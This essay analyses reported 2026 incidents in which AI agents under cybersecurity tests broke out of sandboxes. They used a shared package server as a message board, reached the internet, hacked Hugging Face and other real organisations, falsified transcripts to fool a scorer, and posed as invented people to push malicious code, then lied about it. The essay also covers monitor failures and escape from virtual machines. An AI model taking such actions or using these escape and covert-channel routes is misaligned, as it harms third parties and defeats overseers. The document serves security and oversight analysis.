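OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, while working on a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access. They could still install software from an internal server, which fetched packages from outside.

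In May, during training, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. The shared login OpenAI had given them for fetching packages also let them write where others could read, so they didn't need a software flaw to exchange messages. By the end of the month, some of them had reached the internet through a flaw in the server.

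On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, found that agents had gained administrator rights, and fixed the flaws it had discovered. Tests resumed on 7 July with a fresh server. A day later agents were leaving messages in folder names instead of in files, and had reached the internet through a different flaw. Between 10 and 13 July they used login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on the company's systems and download four private code repositories.

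Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators came from Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models, and spent six days at OpenAI.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased model, and they found each other easily. Agents set up two separate boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. Newcomers often understood very terse messages at once, perhaps because the writers were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks. This is some evidence that copies can settle on a code without arranging it, but it is not a clean test, because OpenAI had trained its models to work together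 through an official messaging tool, and some had improvised other channels during training.

The server also gave the agents a memory that OpenAI had not intended. One agent passed a file of its findings to a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent then directed hundreds of others. Replacing the server in July erased the old messages but not what the model had already learned. OpenAI reports that the unreleased model had trained while the earlier board existed, and that its training had rewarded such improvised collaboration.

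### Two tests with internet access

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

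Claude needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In four runs, it attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In another run, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real machines ran during the hour or so it was available.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounted for 17 of those actions.

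In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that when another user identified the code as malicious, the agent claimed it had been an accident and was now fixed, but the replacement was also malicious. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public notes offering to share the accounts it had created, and later agents used them.

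### What gave way

Lampson assumed that the host could safely run an untrusted program. The table divides the three sets of incidents into eight failures and compares each with that assumption.

| Where and when | What happened | Type of failure | Did it need more than Lampson took as solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, May to July** | Agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages | Shared storage | Yes, but only a simple storage channel |
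| **OpenAI, May** | Agents with limited web access used strangers' login details | Misuse of a permitted connection | No |
| **OpenAI, May to July** | Agents reached the internet through the package server | Ordinary software flaw | No |
| **OpenAI, July** | Agents falsified parts of their own transcripts | Ordinary software flaw | No |
| **OpenAI, 19 July** | Agents took over a machine on which the package server ran | Ordinary software flaw, already public | No |
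| **Anthropic, from April** | Claude broke into three organisations | Misconfiguration | No |
| **AISI, July** | Agents targeted strangers online | Misuse of a permitted connection | No |
| **AISI, July** | An agent left notes and accounts for later agents | Shared storage, reached through a permitted connection | Yes, but only a simple storage channel |

Preventing two of the eight failures needed more than Lampson took as solved, but neither failure was subtle. A note on a shared server is much like the tax program's permanent file in the firm's directory. One of OpenAI's agents called the board it found a "covert mailbox", and security researchers who classify storage channels as covert might agree. In Lampson's sense, however, none of the eight failures used a covert channel. Dividing the incidents differently could change the total, but there would still be no covert channels among them.

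In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the incident a "major security failure" but also described the sandbox as secure. Several commenters objected that a secure sandbox would have held, and one pointed out that OpenAI could have used an air gap. The sandbox was useful because it was connected to the package server, but that connection was also the agents' main way out. OpenAI has since removed the server from that environment.

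OpenAI concludes from the failure that groups of agents make attackers much more capable but do not change the rules of security. It recommends fairly conventional measures, such as giving each program as few permissions as possible, dividing networks into separate parts and using several independent controls. This advice is sensible, but the incident also shows how much can go wrong when one shared service connects the parts.

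### Off-the-shelf virtual machines

A month after his essay on OpenAI, Schneier (2026) wrote of that practice in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, "It won't work." He was introducing an article by someone who had tested whether GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, could get out of ordinary virtual machines. It escaped often enough to remove the tester's doubts. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much code to attack, and that even an innocuous feature such as a display adds more.

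This is to be expected of a guarantee that lasts only until somebody finds a flaw. But Schneier's verdict is broader than the tester's results. A reader's comment below the post quotes the tester as reporting that the same agent failed to escape from Firecracker, a virtual machine designed to expose little code. The agent could freeze the computer, and might have escaped with more time.

Other readers blamed the choice of tool. One argued that people can contain advanced agents during experiments, but that the testers had used the wrong methods. Another said that engineers designed virtual machines to run trusted systems side by side, and recommended a separate computer with few or no connections. A third doubted that the agent would have done so well without access to outside security research.

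A reader also relayed a reply from a maintainer of QEMU, one of the programs in which the agent found flaws. One of the QEMU flaws was in a feature that only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 needed, and the maintainer thought the project should retire that feature. These are blog comments, not experiments, but this one suggests an easy improvement, since an agent can't exploit a feature that the operators have removed.

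Schneier's verdict is therefore sound advice about standard virtual machines used as the only barrier. The Firecracker result suggests that design makes a difference, but it is too limited to show that a better-designed virtual machine would hold for long. It also provides no evidence about agents whose operators have given them an internet connection. AISI's agents had one, and they never tried to get out of their virtual machines.

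### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators did not report any that sought freedom for its own sake. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own trials. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had trained the unreleased model to be persistent, and found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

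OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions at Hugging Face, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had discovered how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

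OpenAI's scorer did not make such a check. The agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks without attacking Hugging Face. On either account, they attacked the company for a test score. This fits what Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own report, told Fortune (2026). He said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do.

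Schneier compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish in an unintended way. Writing before OpenAI and METR published their reports, he supposed that the model took the easier path because it didn't understand the difference between solving the tasks and stealing the answers. The transcripts count against this explanation, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined it because they wanted to help their peers and thought the research would be useful. Schneier also suggests telling agents in future that stolen answers don't count, although he doubts that this would solve the general problem. The instructions in this test already limited them to the intended flaw.

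Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. They believed, as their prompt had told them, that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. They differed in what they did when the evidence began to suggest otherwise:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
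- A newer test model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though only after it had broken in.

Anthropic sees a hopeful trend here but warns that three incidents cannot establish one.

AISI also attributes its agents' conduct to the task, and regards their deception of real people as a by-product of pursuing it. Some prompts misled the agents into believing they could solve the challenge only by exceeding its limits, but agents sometimes behaved the same way even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI has not determined when the agents knew their actions were real.

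The three sets of incidents therefore give mixed support to the expectation that agents will try to act beyond their confinement. In all three, agents did things their testers had not intended, but only OpenAI's agents deliberately got past barriers meant to keep them in. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape, and AISI's agents had little reason to attempt one because they already had internet access.

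OpenAI's agents only partly fit Babcock and colleagues' theory about seeking resources and self-preservation. They gathered passwords, computers and administrator rights in pursuit of a test score, but they were less careful about preserving themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that could make them crash or fail their own tasks, so that other agents could learn from the results.

The agents' motive made no difference to the damage at Hugging Face, but it matters to developers, because agents that break out to pass a test may stop doing so when the tasks are solvable and the instructions are better. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the prompt and supporting software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the agents' tendency to attack its infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If the same factor applied to the 1,200 agents on the board, about 12 would remain, and one agent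 was enough to start the board. Better instructions would presumably do less to restrain an AI that actually wanted to get out.

### Failures that nobody notices

Known failures are a biased sample. Those in the table were discovered because monitoring software flagged unusual activity, a server crashed, or somebody reviewed old transcripts. As Lampson noted, a covert leak need not produce any such sign.

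Even the conspicuous failures took a long time to recognise. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings:

- Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, an alarm led staff to the board, and they decided that the test could continue.
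- In early July, OpenAI repaired the server, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise how important the board was.
- On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic did not find it until late July. By the time it published its report, it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. AISI was quicker, but its agents had been active for about three days when an alarm detected data leaving through an anonymity network. If open attacks can go unnoticed for months, a message sent through small changes in system load could easily never be noticed.

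The transcripts provide some evidence that OpenAI's agents were not using covert channels. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 of them, including the agents' private reasoning, in which the agents openly planned their cheating. An agent that meant to signal through system load would probably have discussed that too. But the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that the model made mistakes, could have misled them, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying.

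At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained results that agents had falsified. The investigators found only small and obvious tests of the technique, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both accounts could be right if the logs accurately recorded results that agents had already falsified.

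None of these systems was superintelligent. OpenAI's agents crashed the server they depended on, and attacked a company to get round a check that did not exist. A more capable AI might use the same ordinary flaws and be harder to detect. The incidents are therefore better evidence of which defences are weak now than of how a superintelligence would behave.

The agents also didn't need a covert channel while easier routes were open. When OpenAI closed the first message board, the agents switched from files to folder names within days. If engineers closed every form of shared storage, agents on the same machine might signal through system load. Even at one bit per second, they could send a 40-character password in a little over five minutes. This would let them keep sharing what they had found, but it would not have got them into Hugging Face, where nobody was listening for a signal.
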